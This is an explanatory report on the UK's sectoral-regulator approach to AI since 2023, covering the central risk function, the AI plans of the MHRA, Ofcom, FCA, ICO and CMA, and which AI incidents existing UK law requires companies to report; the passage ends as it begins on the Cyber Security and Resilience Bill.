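# The UK's sectoral-regulator approach to AI and the place of incident reporting in it

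## How the framework divides work between regulators and central government

The United Kingdom has no general law on artificial intelligence (AI) and no AI regulator. Since March 2023 its governments have relied on sectoral regulators, the existing public bodies that enforce the law in one sector or on one subject, such as medicines, finance or data protection. Each applies the same five principles to AI under its own statutes. A team in central government was responsible for monitoring risks that fell within more than one regulator's remit or within none.

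How well this division of work functions depends a good deal on what regulators and ministers hear about. An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system causes harm. For example, a hospital's triage tool might wrongly rank a patient as low-risk, and the patient might die waiting. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not, such as when a nurse spots the tool's mistake in time. Because no one was harmed, people have little reason to complain, and outsiders will probably learn of the near miss only if someone at the hospital reports it.

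### The white paper of March 2023

The arrangement comes from *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023), a white paper from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which ran AI policy at the time. Rishi Sunak's Conservative government put this formal statement of policy before Parliament on 29 March 2023. DSIT decided against new legislation at the outset, arguing that rigid requirements could hold back innovation and slow the government's response to new technology. It also decided against a new cross-sector AI regulator, which it said would cause confusion and probably clash with regulators who already knew their fields.

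DSIT described the existing law as a complex patchwork of requirements, and businesses had complained that it left them uncertain. To address this, DSIT proposed a common set of principles that regulators would interpret for the uses of AI in their own fields. It thought the rules should depend on the use, so a chatbot that handles customer queries for an online clothing shop should not face the same rules as a similar chatbot that helps with medical diagnosis.

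The five principles are these:

- Safety, security and robustness: AI systems should work reliably and withstand attack throughout their life, and the people responsible for them should keep assessing the risks.
- Appropriate transparency and explainability: the people concerned should be able to find out when and how an organisation uses AI and, to a degree that fits the risk, how the system reaches its decisions.
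- Fairness: AI systems should not undermine legal rights, discriminate unfairly or create unfair market outcomes.
- Accountability and governance: it should be clear who answers for a system at each stage of its supply and use.
- Contestability and redress: people should be able to challenge an AI decision that harms them or puts them at material risk of harm.

The framework had no legal force of its own. Regulators were to apply the principles using their existing powers, largely by writing guidance, and DSIT said the fifth principle created no new rights or routes to redress. DSIT illustrated the approach with a hypothetical recruitment firm whose software shortlists job applicants. Because several regulators have an interest in such a firm, DSIT would encourage the equality regulator, the data protection regulator and the employment agency inspectorate to write joint guidance for it. The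 guidance might cover checks for bias and ways for rejected applicants to object.

Some regulators worried that they lacked the statutory basis to consider the principles. DSIT responded that it might later require regulators to have "due regard" to them. A regulator under this duty would have to be able to show that it had taken the principles into account, but it could conclude that a principle required no measures in its sector. DSIT expected to introduce the duty after a trial period, when parliamentary time allowed, but said it might drop the idea if monitoring showed that regulators were managing without it.

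### What the centre was to do

If every regulator works only within its own remit, somebody has to look at the framework as a whole. Businesses that commented on an earlier policy paper in 2022 had also pressed for more coordination. DSIT therefore gave central government seven tasks, called the central functions: monitoring and evaluating the framework, helping regulators apply the principles coherently, assessing risks across sectors, supporting innovators, educating businesses and the public, watching for new developments, and keeping the framework compatible with other countries' rules. Risk assessment and monitoring matter most for incidents because both depend on a flow of information about what AI does in practice.

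A central risk function inside government was to draw on information from industry, regulators, academics and civil society, along with early signs of new risks from the horizon-scanning staff. With help from skilled computer scientists, it would sort and rank this information to produce a register of AI risks across the whole economy, which regulators could use in their own assessments. Where no regulator was clearly responsible for a serious risk, the central staff would agree with regulators who should take it on, or propose changing a regulator's remit. DSIT wanted the function to cover even improbable catastrophes, including existential risks from artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical AI that would match or exceed people at most economically valuable work.

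Monitoring was meant to assess how well the framework itself was working. It would draw on data from regulators' own activities, evidence from industry and civil society, and lessons from sandboxes, which are schemes that let firms try out new products with a regulator's help. A central evaluation team would choose the metrics and judge whether the framework was reducing unacceptable risks and whether regulators were hindering innovation. It would then advise ministers on changes, such as amending or removing existing rules or intervening further.

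Neither plan included a routine way for DSIT to receive incident reports. DSIT came closest when it said the risk function would learn from sectors with highly developed risk management, including by "looking for examples of how failures and near misses can be recorded". That commitment binds nobody outside the department and doesn't specify which events companies must report, to whom or by when. Regulators receive some incident reports under their own laws, but DSIT undertook only to work with them on how their data might support its monitoring. It also raised the possibility of one statutory reporting requirement, for large language models (the systems behind chatbots) above a certain size, but this would have covered the computing power used to train a model, not what went wrong afterwards.

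### What the February 2024 response added

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) received 409 written responses to its consultation on the white paper. It published the government's reply, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, in February 2024. The reply shares the white paper's title and turns several of its intentions into commitments.

By then DSIT had recruited a central risk team with backgrounds in data science, engineering, economics and law. The team would monitor cross-sector risks and assess whether government and regulators were addressing them effectively. DSIT planned a targeted consultation on the risk register in 2024 and wanted the register to become a "single source of truth" for regulators, government departments and outside groups. A steering committee of government representatives and key regulators was due to start work by spring 2024. DSIT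 also promised to review gaps in regulators' powers and remits, and it asked 14 bodies to publish their plans for AI by 30 April 2024.

DSIT also had £10 million to distribute to regulators for building skills and tools, since some had expertise in AI and others had little. It intended to favour those with less mature expertise. An equal split among the 14 bodies would have given each about £700,000, enough for a small team for a few years.

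DSIT decided not to introduce the statutory duty for now. Most respondents favoured it, although nearly a quarter warned that regulators would need more resources and capability to carry it out, and around a third wanted further legal measures. Others feared that a rushed duty would disrupt regulation and innovation. DSIT concluded that a non-statutory approach "currently offers critical adaptability" and that the regulators' plans and the review of their powers would inform any change to this position.

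The chapters on developers of the most capable models and on the central functions are where a reader would most expect a duty to report incidents, but neither contains one. In the chapter on developers, DSIT discussed obligations it might impose in future, such as transparency about training data, risk management and corporate governance. It also listed voluntary practices, including sharing information with government and giving outsiders a way to report vulnerabilities. These practices could well reveal an incident, but developers were free to decline them. The chapter on the central functions describes a team that would identify, measure and monitor risks with the help of experts in government, industry and academia, but it sets out no way for the team to learn that something had gone wrong. Many respondents told DSIT that existing routes to redress were inadequate, partly because AI-related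 harms can be hard to identify.

### AI that fits no single remit

In 2023 DSIT acknowledged that a large language model was unlikely to fall directly within any one regulator's remit, because firms in many sectors build on the same model, but it thought specific action premature. In 2024 it extended this point to general-purpose systems, meaning models that can perform many kinds of task. It said these systems "do not currently fit neatly within the remit of any one regulator", and that some of their risks might therefore not be mitigated effectively.

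AI supply chains are a problem for this approach. One company trains a model, a second builds it into a product, and a third uses the product on customers, patients or job applicants. Existing law mostly applies to the company using the product, which may be the least able to find or fix a fault in the model. DSIT gave a hypothetical example in which an accountancy firm buys recruitment software and turns down a clearly suitable candidate. She files a discrimination claim, and the investigation shows that the software is biased. Its maker had built it on a foundation model (a general-purpose model that others adapt), which a developer outside the UK had trained on biased employment data. In such a case, it can be hard to apply equality law to anyone except the accountancy firm.

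DSIT acknowledged exceptions. The data protection regulator has taken enforcement action against organisations whose AI systems process personal data. Competition and consumer law can apply to developers as well as the firms that deploy their models, and the medicines regulator can require manufacturers to take unsafe devices off the market. DSIT still judged overall that developers of the most capable general-purpose systems had the least clear legal responsibilities, and that existing regulation covered those systems least, although they presented some of the greatest potential risk.

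Dividing oversight among regulators can make it harder to detect that incidents are related. DSIT considered the case of one biased model used in both healthcare and recruitment. A health regulator might see a few odd clinical outcomes and an equality regulator a few complaints about hiring, and neither would have much reason to suspect a common cause. The central risk team was responsible for making that connection.

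### What became of the plans

DSIT set up the Central AI Risk Function (CAIRF) in autumn 2023, and the fullest public account of it comes from written answers to Parliament. In Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a web record of such answers, the minister Saqib Bhatti said on 19 February 2024 that CAIRF owned the risk register, monitored the risks on it and identified who in government should deal with each. CAIRF had little control over the people responsible. When an MP asked whether DSIT had a deadline for acting once a risk was on the register, Bhatti replied, according to the same record, that the right plan depended on the risk and that in many cases DSIT was not the lead department.

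The government appears never to have published the register. When an MP asked how many risks it contained, the government gave no number but said publication would begin from spring 2024 (Parallel Parliament). Labour won the general election that July and kept the register going. In September the minister Feryal Clark told an MP that it covered risks to national security, the economy and society (Parallel Parliament). In December Lord Vallance told a questioner only that the government was considering how best to engage the public on its understanding of AI risks (Parallel Parliament). Departments and regulators may still have made good use of the register, but the outside groups that DSIT had counted among its users cannot check what is on it.

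Even less public information is available about the steering committee and the powers review. It is unclear whether the committee still meets or whether anyone finished the review. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) concluded that the legal landscape was patchy and that no single body coordinated the regulation of AI, which suggests that the steering committee has little influence, if it still meets.

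Computer Weekly's *Transnational AI regulation needed to protect human rights in the UK* reports that several regulators told the same committee that their greatest hurdle was a lack of resources, not statutory powers. If they are right, the £10 million looks small and the powers review was aimed at the lesser problem. But they were presumably thinking of the areas they already regulate, and extra staff would not make any of them responsible for a general-purpose model.

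The statutory duty never became law. Labour ministers talked about a bill of their own, then said less about it. In July 2025 the government was preparing a consultation on AI legislation, according to Westminster Brief. When a peer pressed for cross-sector legislation that November, the minister replied that the UK already regulates AI according to its context, through existing regulators (Westminster Brief, *Artificial Intelligence Legislation*). In evidence published by UK Parliament, a witness told the human rights committee of a rumour that the consultation had slipped into the new year, and expected the bill to be too narrow to do much about systems already in use. In September 2026, with still no AI statute in place, a government spokesperson conceded in Business Quarter's *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation* (2026) that nobody should assume the existing framework would always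 be sufficient.

### The abolition of DSIT

In July 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, abolished DSIT and shared out its work. The Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of government, took on responsibility for AI strategy, the use of AI in the public sector and the AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, according to its fact sheet of 22 July, *Machinery of Government changes* (2026). Online safety went to an enlarged Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport. A new AI Taskforce would drive overall strategy. Two days later, the Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026) named its chair as Lord (Patrick) Vallance, whose review DSIT had cited in 2023 as a warning against regulating AI too early.

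The details took longer to settle. In a letter reported on 11 September, three ministers admitted that a "small number of policy areas" still had no department and that some staff did not yet know where they would work (Koopman, 2026, *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo*). The business department had taken AI growth, investment and infrastructure. Cyber security had gone to the culture department, which would also become responsible for the data protection regulator. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, was serving in two departments.

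No public source shows where the central risk team went, and the fact sheet does not mention it. The team may have moved to the Cabinet Office, as AI strategy did, but it could equally have been among the areas unallocated in September, or the government may have disbanded it. It is also unclear what happened to the register. This matters to regulators because, under the 2023 plan, a regulator that found a serious risk outside every existing remit was to raise it with central government, and it is no longer obvious whom to contact.

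AISI has the technical expertise to examine such a risk, but it has no regulatory powers and depends on developers' cooperation. Narayan told the Commons on 12 October (*Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026) that the government would also establish a specialist capability to respond to major incidents involving agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. That team would still depend on someone telling it about an incident. In November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee warned in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee disclosure, and listed the absence of mandatory incident reporting among ten critical gaps in the UK's framework for AI safety.

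## What five regulators planned and how they coordinate

### What ministers asked for

Central government had no incident reports of its own, so it relied on regulators to find out what was going wrong with AI. The AI plans that ministers had requested from them by 30 April 2024, known as strategic updates, were one chance to do so. The UK government's *Regulators’ strategic approaches to AI* (2024) lists what each update was to include:

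- the steps the regulator was taking to meet the white paper's expectations
- the AI risks in its sector, and what it was doing about them
- its current ability to deal with AI, compared with what it thought it needed
- its plans for the next 12 months.

Under the second of these, a regulator could have explained how it learns of AI incidents, but ministers did not ask it to. By 1 May the government had collected 13 updates, from bodies as different as the Bank of England and the schools inspectorate Ofsted. The five below cover medical products, communications, finance, personal data and competition.

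In January 2026 ministers wrote again, to 19 regulators. *How will regulators support safe AI-powered innovation* (DSIT and DBT, 2026), from the technology and business departments, lists four of the five as recipients. Ofcom was not listed but still published a new plan that June. By then ministers were more interested in growth. In their letter, *How will regulators enable safe AI-powered innovation*, Kendall and Kyle (2026) asked for plans by May 2026 that would help organisations adopt AI safely. They suggested clearer guidance, shared datasets, sandboxes and approval processes that allow for products changing after approval. Regulators would then report every year on how they had enabled innovation and growth. Those reports were to cover "lessons learned", which could include incidents, but the letter did not repeat the 2024 request for an analysis of risks or of the regulator's own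 capability.

### Medical products: the MHRA

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) already had a clear way to learn about AI failures through the law on medical devices. The Medical Devices Regulations 2002 cover software with a medical purpose, so a program that looks for tumours in scans is a medical device. The MHRA's *Impact of AI on the regulation of medical products* (2024) explains that manufacturers must report incidents to the agency and that anyone can raise a concern through its Yellow Card scheme. The MHRA had already published guidance on reporting software incidents, and it planned new regulations to strengthen manufacturers' duty to report.

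Some of the risks that worried the MHRA may never lead to an incident report. It cited an independent review that warned AI devices could be biased against women, ethnic minorities and disadvantaged groups. If a tool misses slightly more disease in one group than in another, each missed case may look like an ordinary error, and only someone comparing many patients would notice the difference. The MHRA was also concerned about how clinicians and home users interact with devices, and about models that change after they go on sale. It and its American and Canadian counterparts had published principles for predetermined change control plans, in which a manufacturer sets out how it expects to alter a model.

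Many AI products were then in the lowest risk class, so manufacturers could sell them without an independent assessment. The MHRA intended to move many of them into higher classes. It also planned to open the AI Airlock, a sandbox for AI medical devices, in spring 2024, and to publish guidance on cyber security and human factors by spring 2025.

The agency was also using machine learning on its own safety reports. It had used more than 100,000 earlier vaccine reports to train and check a system that codes free-text descriptions of suspected side effects. Staff use the coded fields to look for patterns. A similar tool might help a regulator that received many AI incident reports, provided the people reporting had mentioned the AI.

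For the MHRA, the most significant part of the January 2026 letter was probably the request about products that are regularly updated after approval. Easier updates would let manufacturers fix faults sooner. They would also make incident reports more important, since the version that harms a patient might differ from the assessed version.

### Communications and online safety: Ofcom

Ofcom regulates broadcasting, telecoms, post and online safety. In its strategic update, Ofcom (2024) said it focuses on the services people use rather than the technology behind them. Under the Online Safety Act 2023, for example, platforms must assess the risk that users will encounter illegal content, which could include AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. Ofcom can also use its powers under the Communications Act 2003 to make telecoms providers block numbers that fraudsters use. The Telecommunications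 (Security) Act 2021 requires Ofcom to ensure that providers guard against security risks.

Ofcom grouped AI risks by their effect on consumers. Synthetic media, content that AI has wholly or partly generated, could spread abuse, disinformation and scams. Personalisation could amplify harmful posts or lead to unfair prices. Generative AI could help attackers write malware and find weaknesses in networks. Ofcom planned to consult on online safety codes and to research ways to detect synthetic media.

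One line in Ofcom's work plan deals directly with incidents. Ofcom said it would investigate telecoms providers' reports of security compromises and identify whether AI had played a part. This is useful because Ofcom ignores the underlying technology in most of its work, so it could otherwise record an attack that relied on AI as an ordinary security breach. Ofcom also undertook to raise telecoms security concerns with government, the police and the companies involved, and to work with the Central AI Risk Function. It made no similar commitment to look for AI's role in online safety incidents.

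Since then Ofcom has turned to enforcement. In its plan for 2026/27, Ofcom (2026) said it was the first national regulator to formally investigate Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, over sexualised images. It had also written to communications providers about the security risks of advanced AI after Anthropic previewed its Claude Mythos model, and was preparing for new online safety powers and a role in overseeing data centres. It still described itself as having "a bias against intervention", and the firms it regulates can deploy AI without its approval.

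Ofcom also learns about harm from surveys. In one, 22% of internet users said they had encountered fake or deceptive images or videos online. That shows the problem is common, but a survey cannot show which tool produced a particular image or whether its developer knew about the fault.

### Finance: the FCA

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) thought its existing rules already did much of what the white paper proposed. Its *AI Update*, a response to the 2024 request, matched each of the five principles to rules made under the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000. The Consumer Duty, which took effect in 2023, requires firms to act in good faith towards retail customers and avoid causing foreseeable harm. An insurer might breach this duty if its model gave some groups worse outcomes without an objective justification. At banks, insurers and some other large firms, any use of AI also falls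 within a named senior manager's responsibilities.

The FCA worried that AI could exclude some customers from the market, and that financial firms might come to depend on a few large technology companies. If many banks used the same model, a fault in it could affect all of them at once. The FCA and the Bank of England were developing rules for critical third parties, which are outside suppliers whose failure could threaten the financial system. The Treasury would be able to designate an AI supplier as a critical third party. Few other plans from 2024 could have applied directly to the developer of a shared model.

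The FCA's first priority was to find out how firms were using AI, partly through a third survey with the Bank of England. The update covers preventing harm at length but contains no separate way for firms to report AI incidents. Customers who object to an AI decision can complain to the firm and then to the Financial Ombudsman Service, an independent body that can award compensation. But people can only complain if they know something went wrong, and someone refused a loan may not know that a model was involved.

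The FCA's *Review into the long-term impact of AI on retail financial services*, led by its executive director Sheldon Mills, confirms that the regulator plans no extra rules for AI. It also describes AI Live Testing, a service that firms use to try out AI systems in real conditions under the FCA's oversight. The FCA says a second group of firms has started. The service now gives FCA staff a more direct view of problems as they arise, but only at firms that chose to apply, and careful firms may be more likely to do so.

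The law firm Ropes & Gray reports that in January 2026 the Commons Treasury Committee criticised the FCA, the Bank and the Treasury for a "wait-and-see" approach to AI that exposed consumers to potentially serious harm. The committee asked the FCA to publish practical guidance by the end of 2026 on how its consumer protection rules apply and what it expects of senior managers when AI causes harm.

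### Personal data: the ICO

Banks, hospitals and online platforms all handle personal data, so many AI systems fall under the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) as well as a sectoral regulator. The ICO enforces the UK General Data Protection Regulation and the Data Protection Act 2018. As the FCA notes, these laws require organisations to process personal data fairly and include safeguards for people subject to significant decisions made without human involvement.

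The ICO published its strategic update in late April 2024. Stephenson Harwood's *AI update* lists the ICO's priorities for the year as AI in biometric technology, children's privacy and online tracking. According to Pinsent Masons, the ICO was particularly interested in biometric systems that infer people's emotions or characteristics, and planned to seek views on how organisations should develop and use them. Privacy Laws & Business' *ICO explains its strategic approach to AI* describes the support for organisations unsure of the rules: guidance on explaining AI decisions, a risk toolkit, a sandbox and two advice services.

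Most of this help comes before anything has gone wrong, and none of the three accounts mentions a separate route for AI incidents. Organisations must report many personal data breaches to the ICO. But a recruitment tool can reject people unfairly without losing or leaking any data, and the ICO would probably depend on a complaint or its own investigation to find out.

The ICO's main change of approach was the AI and biometrics strategy it adopted in June 2025, which also covers automated decisions. The ICO (2026) reported on its progress in May 2026, in reply to the ministers' second letter. Wiggin's *ICO outlines its role in enabling AI-powered innovation* lists three aims from that reply: helping organisations benefit from AI, clarifying the standards they must meet, and giving the public transparency and control over their data. Transparency would make complaints more likely, because people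 would know when an organisation had used AI on their data.

### Competition and consumers: the CMA

The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) works across the whole economy, mainly under the Competition Act 1998, the Enterprise Act 2002 and consumer protection law. In its strategic update, the CMA (2024) was most concerned that a few large technology firms could control the computing power, data and other inputs that AI developers need, and use that control to weaken rivals. It also warned that pricing algorithms could help firms collude, and that recommendation systems could favour a platform's own products.

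The CMA described risks to consumers from false information, manipulation and personalised prices. It illustrated the first with a BBC article about Air Canada, whose chatbot had given a passenger incorrect advice. The update does not discuss how the CMA would learn of similar cases in the UK. The CMA planned further research on AI chips, closer scrutiny of partnerships between technology firms and AI developers, and a joint statement with the ICO. It was also considering guidance on consumer chatbots.

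The biggest change since then has been to the CMA's powers. Parliament passed the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act in May 2024, and the new powers took effect in 2025. The CMA can now fine companies for breaking consumer law without first going to court. It can also observe and test the algorithms of the most powerful digital firms, once it has designated them. Such testing can help detect harms that nobody would think to report. Shoppers who see only their own price, for example, cannot tell whether a seller is charging them more than other people.

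The CMA also warned that new AI rules so burdensome that only large firms could meet them would protect the incumbents it was worried about. A reporting duty that applied equally to a start-up and to Google could have the same effect.

### The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum

The CMA, FCA, ICO and Ofcom coordinate through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), the main forum for digital regulation. It is voluntary and has no statutory powers over its members, so it cannot decide which regulator should lead or make one open an investigation. The MHRA, which has a well-established system of incident reports, is not a member. The CMA said that the DRCF also held quarterly roundtables with 11 other regulators.

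The DRCF's best-known AI project was the AI and Digital Hub, a government-funded pilot. JD Supra's *The UK’s CMA and AI Foundation Models* (2024) reports that it opened in April 2024 and was to take applications until April 2025. The Hub offered free, informal advice to innovators whose questions fell within the remits of several members. A company building an AI tool for financial advice, for instance, could ask about both consumer protection and personal data in one application instead of approaching the FCA and ICO separately. The DRCF planned to publish case studies so that other firms could learn from the answers.

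The members had not settled on a replacement more than a year after applications were due to close. WiredGov's *Ofcom’s Strategic Approach to AI, 2025/26* says Ofcom planned to develop a successor with the rest of the DRCF. In June 2026 Ofcom said the members were still considering options, including generative AI tools. They were also working on a prototype digital library, according to techUK's *ICO publishes update to government on economic growth commitments*. That month the government announced an advisory AI Growth Lab, which would also bring regulators together to answer innovators' questions. The ICO (2026) said the lab would start with legal services and conveyancing.

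The DRCF also does research. In 2024 its members were studying how to audit algorithms, what fairness means in automated decisions and how well consumers understand generative AI, and they planned work on deepfakes.

None of the work that the members describe involves receiving or pooling incident reports. The Hub advised firms on products they wanted to launch and did not take reports of products that later failed. Suppose a bank's chatbot misled customers about a loan and also revealed their account details. The FCA might hear about the first problem and the ICO about the second. Their staff could share what they knew, and may well do so in serious cases, but there is no public sign of a shared record that would prompt them to. Ofcom discussed with the government, partly through the DRCF, how regulators might engage with the Central AI Risk Function, which would have been a natural place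 for such a record.

### Uneven resources and gaps between remits

A report is of little use if nobody at the regulator has the time or skills to investigate it. Four of the regulators gave these staff figures in 2024:

| Regulator | Staff | Area of work |
|---|---|---|
| MHRA | About 3 full-time equivalents, expected to reach about 7.5 in 2024/25 | AI medical devices |
| Ofcom | About 60 AI experts | Data and technology across its sectors |
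| FCA | More than 75 data scientists recruited | Data and technology across the FCA |
| CMA | More than 80 people | Data science, engineering, behavioural science and digital forensics |

These figures count different things, so the gap is smaller than it looks. The MHRA had about 15 more full-time equivalents working on its own use of AI, and many of the CMA's staff were not AI specialists. But three people is a small team for AI medical devices, particularly when the MHRA was planning to scrutinise many of these products more closely. Across all the updates, Mondaq's *Artificial intelligence UK Regulatory Outlook May 2024* (2024) found that regulators varied widely in how far they had engaged with AI.

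The main regulators told a parliamentary committee at the time that they were "well-placed to respond" to AI in their sectors, according to Gilbert + Tobin's *Will the UK’s unique AI regulatory model survive its election*. By February 2026, regulators were complaining to the Joint Committee on Human Rights about their resources and asking for closer cooperation, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*. The article reports that at least 13 regulators have remits relating to AI.

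The Joint Committee on Human Rights was more concerned about the gaps between those remits. After taking more than 70 written submissions and holding ten oral evidence sessions, it concluded in September 2026 that the gaps would leave some people harmed by AI without redress. Its examples included software that flags workers for disciplinary action without reasonable cause. A worker flagged this way might have a data protection complaint, a discrimination claim or an employment dispute, and could easily take it to the wrong body. The committee also found that large developers have too much freedom to pass liability to the organisations that deploy their systems. This aggravates the supply-chain problem that DSIT had acknowledged, and a developer that could explain an incident may never hear about it.

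Extra staff would do little to help the worker facing disciplinary action unless the regulators also agreed on who should handle such cases, and the DRCF cannot make them agree. The committee's preferred solution was a new AI regulator.

Like remits, funding is unsettled. In October 2025 a witness told the same committee that the government had announced no plans to address "significant gaps in regulatory capability and resourcing", according to evidence published by UK Parliament. In their template letter to the 19 regulators three months later, ministers asked for new plans and annual reports but did not mention funding for them.

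## Which AI incidents must already be reported, and to whom

No general UK law requires a company to report an event because AI caused it. Existing reporting duties depend on the kind of harm or failure, such as a leak of personal data, an injury involving a medical device or an outage at a bank. If AI causes one of these, the company must report it on the same terms as if an employee or ordinary software had caused it. The company usually doesn't have to report other kinds of harm caused by AI to anyone.

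Many other countries are in a similar position. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) found that reporting duties mostly used channels set up under older regimes. The duties therefore fell on organisations that use AI or sell products containing it, and rarely on the developers of general-purpose models.

The UK reporting channels for personal data, medical devices, financial firms and telecoms networks are likely to pick up the most AI incidents. Some other fields, such as aviation and workplace safety, have their own channels.

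### Personal data breaches

The duty to report to the ICO covers almost every organisation that handles personal data, but it applies only when security fails. The ICO's *Personal data breaches* defines a breach as a security failure that leads to the loss, destruction, alteration or disclosure of personal data, or to unauthorised access to it. A bank chatbot has probably caused a breach if it shows one customer another's account details, but not if it gives a customer bad advice about her own account.

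The organisation that decides how the data is used must report the breach to the ICO within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, where feasible, unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. If the risk is high, the organisation must also tell the people affected. A supplier that processes data for a client has to inform the client, not the ICO. If an AI supplier's product leaked data from 20 clients, the ICO could receive 20 separate reports, or fewer if some clients judged that the leak was unlikely to put people at risk.

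The ICO uses the reports to look for trends and decide whether to investigate. It may also pass information to other regulators, including the FCA, according to its *UK GDPR data breach reporting (DPA 2018)*.

The ICO may not learn from a breach report that AI was involved. The February 2022 version of its form, *Report a personal data breach*, has a question about whether a cyber incident caused the breach but none about AI. In its statistics, the ICO counts a breach as "cyber" only if it involves a malicious third party (*Incident categories*). A chatbot that leaked data by mistake would therefore count as non-cyber, along with emails sent to the wrong person. Unless the organisation mentioned the chatbot in its description, nobody could later identify the case as one involving AI.

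### Medical devices

The MHRA's rules are the best suited to AI, because a wrong answer from medical software can itself be a reportable incident. Under the MHRA's *Vigilance reporting requirements*, the manufacturer or its UK representative must report serious incidents, worrying trends and any corrective action taken for safety reasons, such as a recall.

Serious incidents include those that might have led to death or a serious decline in someone's health, so manufacturers must report some near misses. For example, a manufacturer may have to report a triage tool's mistake even if a nurse catches it in time.

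Manufacturers must report immediately, and no later than two calendar days after learning of a serious public health threat, or ten after learning of a death or an unexpected serious deterioration, according to Imperial College London's *Idea to adoption part 9 post market surveillance*. For other serious incidents the limit is 15 days.

According to Burges Salmon's *MHRA publishes new adverse incidents guidance for software as a medical device*, the MHRA expects most harm from medical device software to be indirect, for example when a wrong result delays a diagnosis. The MHRA's examples of reportable problems include AI diagnostic and triage tools that fail to identify abnormalities.

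The weakness in the manufacturer's duty to report is that it depends on the manufacturer learning of the incident. Hospitals and GPs see the errors first, but reporting them to the MHRA is best practice for them, not a legal requirement, according to the NHS's *Reporting safety issues about medical devices to the MHRA*. When a member of the public or a clinician uses the Yellow Card scheme, the MHRA can notify the manufacturer, which must then make its own report if the incident was serious. The manufacturers' guidance also excludes devices that hospitals make in-house, which have separate guidance (the MHRA's *Introduction and scope*).

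The MHRA has made it fairly easy to report AI problems. The Yellow Card scheme has a separate form for medical software, which people reach by choosing "standalone software and medical device apps" from a menu (the MHRA's *Electronic Prescribing and Medicines Administration Systems*). That option doesn't distinguish AI from other software, so the MHRA has to identify reports involving AI from the description or from knowing the product.

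The MHRA has also urged GPs to report every suspected inaccuracy in the AI tools they use, including invented content in appointment summaries, according to Pulse Today's *MHRA asks GPs to report all AI inaccuracies to Yellow Card scheme*. GPs may not think it worth filling in a form for an invented sentence they can delete in a few seconds.

### Financial firms

Financial firms currently report incidents under broad rules. Principle 11 of the FCA's Principles for Businesses requires a firm to disclose anything about itself that the FCA would reasonably expect to know. Section SUP 15.3 of the FCA's handbook adds more specific requirements, including immediate notice of the most serious matters.

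The FCA's *Reporting operational incidents* lists signs that an incident is serious enough to report, such as a material disruption to services, a large number of affected customers or a significant loss of data. A firm reports such an incident by contacting its supervisor or submitting a form. Payment firms must report major incidents within four hours.

Some firms told the FCA that they were unsure what to report, and many took several days to report an incident. From 18 March 2027, new reporting rules will apply to almost all the firms the FCA regulates. The FCA's *Operational Incident Reporting* (2026) defines an operational incident as one or more linked events that disrupt a firm's operations and, as a result, either disrupt a service to an outside user or affect the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of that user's data.

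A firm must report an incident if it reasonably believes that it poses a risk:

- of intolerable harm to consumers from which they cannot easily recover
- to the safety and soundness of the firm or others in the market
- to the stability or integrity of the market, or to confidence in the financial system.

The firm must report as soon as practicable, which the FCA expects to be within 24 hours of the firm deciding that the incident meets a threshold. Payment firms will keep their four-hour deadline, which runs from when they first detect the incident. Firms need not report near misses through the new system, although they may still have to tell their supervisor about a serious one under Principle 11.

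The new rules cover some AI failures more clearly than others. A fraud model that wrongly froze thousands of accounts would clearly disrupt a service, but a lending model that ran smoothly while turning down the wrong people probably would not. Whether a wrong credit score affects the "integrity" of a customer's data is open to argument, but the FCA's examples are mostly outages, failed upgrades and cyber attacks.

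The FCA intends to use the reports to decide where to step in, to spot problems affecting many firms and to share lessons with the industry. It may not be able to count the AI cases, though. The FCA's *Summary of the changes to the Reporting Fields Document post-consultation* lists the categories of cause, none of them specific to AI: hazards, human factors, system and process failures, failures of outside suppliers and malicious acts. About 90% of firms will use a short form on which giving the cause is optional.

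The new regime's supplier registers might help more. Each year, larger firms will have to submit a register of their important suppliers, including some further down the supply chain (the FCA's *Operational Incident and Third Party Reporting* (2026)). If many banks depended on the same AI developer, the FCA might be able to see this from the registers before anything went wrong.

### Telecoms networks

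Providers of public telecoms networks and services must tell Ofcom about security compromises that significantly affect those networks or services. The Communications Act 2003, as amended in 2021, defines a compromise to include anything that affects a network's availability, performance or functionality. An AI tool that misrouted traffic and cut off a city could therefore trigger the duty even if no attacker was involved.

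The Act also covers one kind of near miss. If an intruder gains a position from which they could cause a significant compromise later, the provider must report it even if customers haven't noticed anything yet.

Providers must report as soon as reasonably practicable. In its guidance, Ofcom asks for urgent reports within three hours and most others within 72. Ofcom can then investigate, alert the government and warn other providers or the public. The Act does not require providers to say whether AI was involved, so identifying AI's role depends on Ofcom, which undertook in 2024 to look for AI when it investigates these reports.

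### Online platforms and consumer markets

Ofcom has no comparable channel for online safety. The Online Safety Act requires platforms to give users a way to complain, but not to notify Ofcom when an AI feature harms someone. The Act also requires platforms to report child sexual abuse material to the National Crime Agency, but those reports are about the material, not the reliability of the tool that produced it.

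Ofcom instead relies on complaints, research, news coverage and its power to demand information from platforms. It doesn't resolve individual complaints, though it can use them to decide what to investigate.

Businesses likewise have no duty to tell the CMA when their chatbot misleads customers or their pricing algorithm begins to collude with a rival's. Companies that confess to a cartel can avoid a fine or have it reduced. This gives them a reason to report collusion they know about, but they may not know when a pricing algorithm is colluding.

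### What the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would add

Operators of essential services such as energy, transport, water and healthcare already have to report serious incidents affecting their computer systems, under the Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018. So do some digital services. The usual deadline is 72 hours.

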